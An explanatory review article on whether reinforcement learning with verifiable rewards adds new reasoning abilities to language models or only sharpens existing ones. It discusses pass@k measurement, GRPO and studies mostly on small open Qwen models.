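# Testing whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning to large AI models when the base model is not available

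## What a clean test of reinforcement learning needs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long text, its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was among the first, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Such models score far higher on competition mathematics and programming than the models they were built from, and people usually attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and the training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

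It is hard to tell how much of a newer model's improvement over an older one comes from reinforcement learning, because developers seldom change one thing at a time. They may also have improved the training text, trained the model on long solutions written by another system, or let it write ten times as much before answering. Any of these can raise scores without reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds published results on both sides. The obvious test is to give the same problems to the model from just before reinforcement learning and the model from just after. Anyone can do this with small open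 models, but outsiders rarely can with the largest ones, partly because of how developers train them.

### The stages of training

A developer trains a large model in stages, and each stage normally starts from the weights (the model's numerical parameters) produced by the previous one. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Most companies keep their intermediate checkpoints private, but with *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380 checkpoints covering every training stage of six models, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters.

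Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model gets most of its knowledge and its command of language by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of this material.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective set of data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work, and extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens. Other developers use much less data at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training. The base model is the model produced by pretraining and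 any mid-training.

Base models are increasingly trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. According to its *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the company Zyphra included long chains of thought in every phase of pretraining and mid-training, partly to give reinforcement learning the strongest possible start. These chains of thought made up most of the mid-training mix.

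The next stage is often long chain-of-thought fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to reproduce long worked solutions so that it learns to try an approach, check the result and abandon approaches that fail. If a different, usually stronger, model wrote the solutions, this is also called distillation. Hu and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

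After that the order varies. To make R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on thousands of example solutions, applied reinforcement learning, and sampled answers from the result. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a selection of those answers and on material unrelated to reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning, which now also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, each starting from the mid-trained model, merged their weights into a single model, and only then fine-tuned on demonstrations.

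So "before reinforcement learning" can refer to different points in the pipeline. The important one for a test is the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which a particular run of reinforcement learning began. This may be a base model, but in R1's last round it was a fine-tuned model that had learned partly from the answers of an earlier model DeepSeek had already trained by reinforcement learning.

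### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots used a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a variant in which a program checks whether the answer is right instead. This limits the method to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests.

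DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, shows the method at its barest, because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model with no fine-tuning on reasoning examples in between. Researchers call this pure RL. One training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checked every final answer and gave a reward for a correct one. (An equally weighted reward went to answers that kept to the required format.)
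3. For each answer the algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, computed an "advantage": the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights made the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes, a cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy, kept the model from lurching.

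Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format reward is the same for all. The average reward for correctness is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every part of a correct answer more likely, including any useless steps, because the program checks only the result. DeepSeek repeated this training step 10,400 times, and R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

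When all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so every correctness advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the question. A question that the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in about 28% of such groups. At one success in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains anything to reinforce. RLVR therefore mostly reinforces what the model can already do occasionally, which makes the sceptical view of it plausible even without an experiment, but doesn't prove it. Practice on problems the model can sometimes solve could build skills that carry over to problems it can't yet solve, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

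### Pass@k and why the curves can cross

Benchmarks usually report average accuracy with one attempt per problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rise from 30% to 60%. This could mean that the model solves new problems, or that it fails less often on problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the model repeated attempts at each problem.

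Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. The measure comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited it to Kulal and colleagues and gave it the form now in use. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the same measure "coverage". On a benchmark of real software bugs, they raised it from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, without further training.

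Drawing exactly k answers and noting whether one is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers per problem, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Say a model writes 10 answers and 1 is right. There are 252 ways to pick 5 of the 10, and 126 of them miss the correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 10% and compute 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the estimate over all its problems.

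In a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, the starting checkpoint solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting checkpoint, pass@k | After reinforcement learning, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.2% | 50.0% |
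| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores more than seven times as high as the starting checkpoint. The starting checkpoint is ahead from the fourteenth attempt on, because it eventually gets to B and the trained model never does. A benchmark table that reports only the first row would not show the loss of B.

Real models do this too. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model after long reinforcement learning with its starting checkpoint on a leg-counting puzzle. With one attempt per question, the trained model succeeded on 28% of questions and the starting checkpoint on 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model reached only 30%, while the starting checkpoint reached 40%. The best-known examples of this reversal are in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues,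 2025), from a group at Tsinghua University that worked mainly with small open models.

In mathematics, a high value of k makes it more likely that a model will reach the right answer at least once through faulty reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand attempts has many chances to hit the right one by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read samples of the chains of thought by hand. Code that has to pass a full set of tests is much harder to get right by accident.

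### Sharpening, expansion and the sampling budget

Problem A in the table shows sharpening, in which correct answers that the model could already produce become more frequent. Expansion would be a problem C that the trained model solves within some number of attempts and the starting checkpoint does not solve in the same number. One run can do both while also losing the ability to solve problems like B. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve early on, then expands it if training continues long enough. Hu and colleagues point to a different condition in recent work, where reinforcement learning expands that range only if earlier training has supplied the component skills.

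Whether a problem counts as newly solved after reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the two models are given. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token with a function called the softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite answer that the sampling rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, the starting checkpoint would solve every problem, and so would a program that picks tokens at random. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve "at any sampling budget", but they could only count problems that it failed to solve in 64 attempts.

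*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each problem, and its pass@4 was already 0.60. A single-attempt benchmark would still count all 29 as new successes.

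Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it fails 64 times out of 64, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. Some of the problems that only one model solves will be due to luck, so a test should count both those that only the trained model solves and those that only the starting model solves. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that need two searches in sequence. The trained model alone solved 5, and the starting model alone solved 1. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had not covered, each model alone solved 3, so the 5-to-1 split is only suggestive. Wu and colleagues made far more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the task. For the second version of their main model,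 they counted 48 questions gained and 175 lost.

The test budget includes the length limit as well as the number of attempts. Reasoning models write at length, and an answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting checkpoints and split each change in accuracy into finishing in time, being right once finished, and solving problems that the other model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. On one group of problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting checkpoints scored 0.44. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting checkpoints scored 0.80. Testing only at the short limit would have made a difference in length look like a difference in reasoning.

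Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how freely a model departs from its likeliest tokens. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. For agents that use tools, Zhai and colleagues also consider the number of rounds of interaction, because an agent limited to one search can't answer a question that takes two, however many times it retries. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls for giving both models equal budgets. A comparison needs at least that, and it is better to report results over many budgets than at a single one.

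### Why the answer matters

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens abilities the starting checkpoint already has, that checkpoint limits what training can achieve, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that effort should then go into pretraining and data. If it expands those abilities, better reinforcement learning is the way forward. Under sharpening, gains should slow as the trained model's single-attempt accuracy approaches the accuracy its starting checkpoint reaches with many attempts, and forecasters could estimate the outcome of a training run before paying for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, sampling base models in various ways, with up to 16 attempts, to approximate the models' scores after reinforcement learning. Their average error was 3.4 percentage points on one 7-billion-parameter model, and 5.1 points when they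 fitted the method without any data from trained models. They tie the result to one training recipe and warn against using it as a general predictor.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones also matters to anyone who wants to know what a model could be trained to do. An evaluator might sample a model a thousand times on a dangerous task and see no success. If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, that is fairly good evidence that another round of it would not produce the dangerous ability either. If it can add abilities, the evidence is much weaker. Engineers face a practical version of the question. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, advises readers whose success rate has stopped changing to check first whether the task is within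 the model's reach, and directs them to distillation from a teacher.

### Three conditions

Yue and colleagues wanted to extend their test to the largest models and explained why they mostly could not. OpenAI had not published the base model of o1, Alibaba had mixed reinforcement learning with fine-tuning in Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero ran too slowly on the team's hardware. A clean test therefore needs an available base model, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning alone, and hardware that can run both fast enough.

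1. Researchers can sample from the starting checkpoint.
2. Only reinforcement learning separates the two models.
3. Researchers can afford enough samples from both.

Sampling the base model means running the checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from, through downloaded weights or a paid service, with control over output length and temperature. An older model from the same company is suitable only if there is good reason to think the training run started from it.

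A clean test compares two checkpoints that differ only by reinforcement learning, and the earlier one does not have to be a base model. If a run began from a distilled model, a tester can compare that model with the one the run produced, although the result does not show what distillation had already added. Fine-tuning between the two checkpoints spoils the comparison, because solutions from a stronger teacher can introduce abilities that the starting checkpoint lacked. The largest K2 model, for example, went through more fine-tuning after its reinforcement learning, so a tester needs the intermediate checkpoints that the K2 Team released rather than the final model.

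Sampling more answers per problem quickly becomes expensive. The 2024 AIME is a small benchmark of 30 problems, but drawing 1,024 answers to each from both models takes 61,440 answers. At R1-Zero's initial training limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, that could come to 2 billion tokens. This is affordable for models with a few billion parameters, and their developers often publish the weights from before and after reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence in the dispute therefore comes from small open models, especially Alibaba's Qwen family.

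## Small open Qwen models: the test when everything is available

Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen base models, and several are small enough to train on a single machine. Outside groups have trained them with reinforcement learning alone and released the resulting models, so each base model and its trained version meet all three conditions for a clean test. The best-known comparison is by Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reinforcement learning made their models much more accurate with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models usually solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts.

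DeepSeek's researchers had noticed the same pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO, on one model and two benchmarks. Yue and colleagues tested it far more widely and drew a stronger conclusion, that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can reach. Several of their critics have reproduced the crossing curves, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them.

### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

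For mathematics, the team used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised for mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection whose developers applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct final answers. The team added two models with stronger results on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

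The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. All models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The team sampled 1,024 answers per problem on the two smallest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC23, and usually 128 on the others. The prompts included no worked examples for either model in a pair. Base models often fail to follow the required format without such examples, so this choice probably lowered their scores more than those of the trained models.

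The trained models led on every benchmark with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The results were much the same for programming and for mathematics with diagrams, where training started from instruction-tuned or distilled models.

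Results for individual problems are more informative than averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model solved 18 problems within 128 attempts that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved 5 that the base model missed. The base model solved those 5 too when it had 1,024 attempts.

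Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. For testing, they used 821 held-out problems from the same collection and MATH500, which comes from a different source. All figures in the table are percentages.

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
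|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by about 3 points. Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones, and held-out pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. At 256 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 58 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on a small set of problems.

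Early in training, coverage barely changed. The team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on MATH500. One of them, Reinforce++, beat the base model on all three sets of problems, by 0.5 or 0.6 points. Differences this small could be noise, but they don't support a rule that reinforcement learning always shrinks coverage. Yue and colleagues were more cautious in their conference talk than in the paper's abstract, saying that current methods "rarely expand" what a model can solve and limiting the conclusion to reinforcement learning in the open-source community.

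### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

Yue and colleagues checked how much lucky guesses had inflated pass@k. They took GSM8K questions that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every chain of thought that ended in the right answer. The base model had 25 such questions and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25.

For AIME 2024, the team removed questions that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, leaving 18 of 30. The base model had solved seven of these, each in under 5% of its attempts. It had at least one valid chain of thought for five of the seven and none for another. The team set the last one aside because the solution skipped steps. The trained model had valid reasoning for four of six. These checks show that the base model's rare successes are not all luck, but they cover very few hard problems.

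In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale and came to a different view. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the usual formula but counts an answer as correct only if its chain of thought is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1 judged every chain of thought several times.

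On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was scored as well, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result matters more, because the base model's training data predates that contest. On MATH500 and AMC23 the two models differed little, because the base model soon found sound solutions. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

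The result weakens the claim that the base model can already do everything the trained model does. But it depends on the judge, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge is fallible, although they checked some of its verdicts by hand. They require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a solution that skips steps may fail even when the idea is right. Teaching a model to write out its steps could therefore look like teaching it to reason.

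Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, and that a share p of the model's attempts is sound. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

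- sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning gets about +1.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. But the derivation requires a group with both successes and failures, so it applies only to problems the model already solves sometimes. It explains how good reasoning becomes more frequent, which is a useful kind of sharpening. Wen and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee improvement on other problems.

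Programming benchmarks leave much less room for lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues cite NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported higher pass@k after reinforcement learning at up to 1,024 attempts, with a particularly persistent lead on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on an earlier edition of that benchmark with other models, and lucky guesses can't explain the difference.

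### Distillation and the perplexity test

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, one trained with reinforcement learning and one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on R1's solutions. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one. This helps to rule out the possibility that the curves cross only because many attempts always favour the less-trained model.

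Distillation added something the base model lacked, but the experiment doesn't show how the teacher, R1, acquired it. R1's solutions may have contained methods it learned during its own reinforcement learning, or methods its much larger base model already had.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's solutions were ones that the base model might have written. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens,

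perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. The team took two AIME 2024 problems, drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and measured how surprising all of them were to the base model. The trained model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. In a separate check on ten problems, the trained model's answers became less surprising to the base model as training went on. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's repertoire.

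But perplexity is an average over tokens, and wordy text lowers it. For example, if the base model gives 490 routine tokens in a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9 each, and the ten tokens that express the key idea only 0.001 each, the perplexity is about 1.27. That looks unremarkable, yet the base model would write those ten tokens in sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Adding 500 tokens that restate the question, again at 0.9 each, lowers the perplexity to about 1.19 without making the key idea any more likely.

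The test also used the wrong kind of problem for detecting expansion. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved no problem that the base model had not also solved, so its answers there could hardly reveal a new ability. The low perplexity fits the sharpening account, but counting solved problems gives much stronger evidence.

### Lost variety and overtraining

A trained model's attempts tend to resemble one another. If it has learned a better method but uses it every time, it gains little from more attempts, while the base model keeps trying different approaches. The trained model could then fall behind at large k even though its best reasoning has improved.

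Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random, token by token, as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still fell short of the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain about the next token while their final answers became more alike. Raising the temperature may therefore vary the wording without bringing back the methods that training has suppressed.

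*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built Codex) attributes the loss to overtraining, which means continuing to train on problems the model can already solve within 256 attempts. A typical run draws eight answers per problem. If on average one of them is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from certainty by about one part in 10¹⁵. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the model's answers on a few favoured approaches.

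After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, the share of them that it solved at least seven times out of eight had risen from 16% to 64%. On two harder benchmarks, going from five passes to 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This resembles the later steps of Yue and colleagues' training run, which made even more passes over fewer problems.

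Chen and colleagues then followed 976 problems that the model had not trained on. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711. Pass@256 can therefore fall overall even when the trained model solves some problems that the base model failed on.

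Some of these gains are luck, and Chen and colleagues calculated how much luck could explain. If a problem's success rate stays the same and the model solves it c times in 512 attempts, half before training and half after, the probability that every success falls in the second half is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

That is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 problems gained at the end had five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 lost. If nothing had changed, such gains and losses would be about equally common. The losses are therefore well established, but three gains among so many problems could easily be chance.

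Their training experiment gives better evidence that the recipe matters. They updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. Standard GRPO produces no update from such a group, so they penalised each wrong answer directly, which makes failed approaches less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. But the model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed eight times. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time.

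A refined version of the method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30 in one training run. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, while a standard algorithm lost 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on Minerva. The method mostly prevents losses, which shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics need not reduce coverage.

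Grading also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, and this more lenient rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. They attribute part of the early gain from reinforcement learning to better presentation of answers rather than better reasoning.

### Longer training and help at the boundary

Yue and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is exploration. During reinforcement learning, the model samples its answers one token at a time, following patterns it learned in pretraining. It almost never produces a solution far outside those patterns, so there is no such solution to reward. In their talk, they suggested broader training data, better exploration methods, feedback on intermediate steps, and tools that bring in new information.

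An NVIDIA team had already argued for longer and broader training in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. The team thought earlier experiments may have covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss of coverage, as measured by pass@k. Four of the team's eight members later worked with Wu and colleagues, whose model lost the ability to solve far more questions than it learned to solve. Long training may teach a model some new things but cause it to lose more old ones.

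In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they drew 256 answers per training problem to find problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

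Before training, the five models together had 538 failures, counting a problem once for each model that could not solve it in 256 attempts. Training turned 226 of these into successes. The total fell to 350, so the models also failed 38 problems they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

This gain is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods, as they do in distillation. Cai and colleagues compare the full procedure with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but neither comparison isolates what the fine-tuning contributed. The experiment shows that a few dozen outside examples, followed by reinforcement learning, can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

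Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that one of the five models, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. A model built for long mathematical reasoning should do much better, so its answers may have hit a length limit, or the grader may have failed to read them. That model and Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 9.2% on MATH500, account for 331 of the 538 initial failures and 129 of the 226 successes. Part of the improvement may come from finishing answers and formatting them correctly.

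The average loss under ordinary reinforcement learning was small, but individual results varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18.2 points of pass@256 on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B gained 24.4 points on AIME 2025. A result for one small model doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even one of nearly the same size.

### Tasks with several steps

In the mathematics experiments, the trained model led with few attempts and the starting model overtook it with more. The reverse happened in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, where the model had to gather information over several steps. The starting checkpoint was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Half of the 200 training questions needed two searches in sequence, for example to identify a film's director and then look up the director's nationality. On the 100 test questions of this type, the starting model scored 36.3%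 with one attempt and the trained model scored 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and by 64 attempts had solved 81 questions, compared with 77 for the starting model.

That difference comes from five questions gained and one lost, and six coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model again gained five and lost one. Pooling the two sets gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The pooled result strengthens the case for expansion, but the same gain on independent searches undercuts Zhai and colleagues' claim that the effect is specific to searches that depend on each other.

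They also fine-tuned the starting model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions. That version solved only 73 of the 100 sequential questions, so exposure to the training questions can't explain the gain. Zhai and colleagues present the unchanged total on their MATH500 mathematics problems as agreeing with Yue and colleagues. But they had left mathematics out of the training, so the result shows only that learning to search left the model about as good at mathematics as before.

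The trained model's successes showed little sign of new strategies. Neither model benefited much from more than two rounds of searching. The base model's perplexity was higher on the reasoning (3.08) than on the search queries (2.07). The researchers explain the trained model's success as a shift towards strategies it already had, especially ones that made better use of the search results. Sharpening individual steps can therefore expand the set of complete tasks that a model solves.

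This effect grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), so 1,024 attempts give it about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99% per step, in 82%. In practice, the trained model has a new ability, even though the starting model could already perform every step.

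This argument has two limits. First, if training only makes existing steps more reliable, the model still can't do a task that needs a step it can't perform. Second, reinforcement learning can hardly begin on the full task, because only about one in 65,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. So the model has to practise on shorter tasks and carry the skill over to longer ones.

Experiments on combining skills suggest that this can work under some conditions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning alone, their models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on chains of two mathematics problems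 improved accuracy on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are average accuracy, so they don't show whether coverage grew.

Training on the component skills separately seems to be much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at individual mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but did not reliably combine them, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that, on tasks about data structures, a model has to practise the combined task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to longer ones if the model had first seen worked two-part examples, but brought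 no improvement without them. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

### What is settled, and for which models

The table counts the problems that models gained and lost in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Attempts per problem | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 0 | 4 |
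| Yue and colleagues, MATH500 | 128 | 5 | 18 |
| Chen and colleagues, three mathematics benchmarks | 256 | 38 | 152 |
| Wu and colleagues, after long reinforcement learning | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 | 175 |
| Zhai and colleagues, questions needing two searches | 64 | 10 | 2 |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher's solutions | 256 | 226 | 38 |

The main finding is secure for small models trained on mathematics with ordinary methods. Reinforcement learning greatly improves single-attempt accuracy, but at large k the trained model usually solves no more problems than its starting checkpoint, and often fewer. In the three larger comparisons without a teacher or a search tool, the models lost between 3.6 and 4 problems for each one they gained.

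The evidence doesn't firmly support the broader claim that reinforcement learning can't expand what a small model solves. Changes to the training recipe can prevent most of the loss, and combined tasks and tools leave more room for gains. The trained models may also reason better on hard mathematics, even where they solve no more problems, but that conclusion depends on trusting an automated judge.

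These results don't settle what happens in large models. Most of the experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a few hundred to a few thousand training problems, and a single type of task. Yue and colleagues leave open whether the pattern would hold if developers spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. A larger base model also occasionally solves more of the hard problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. That could produce more sharpening, or it could supply the component skills a model needs to solve new problems.

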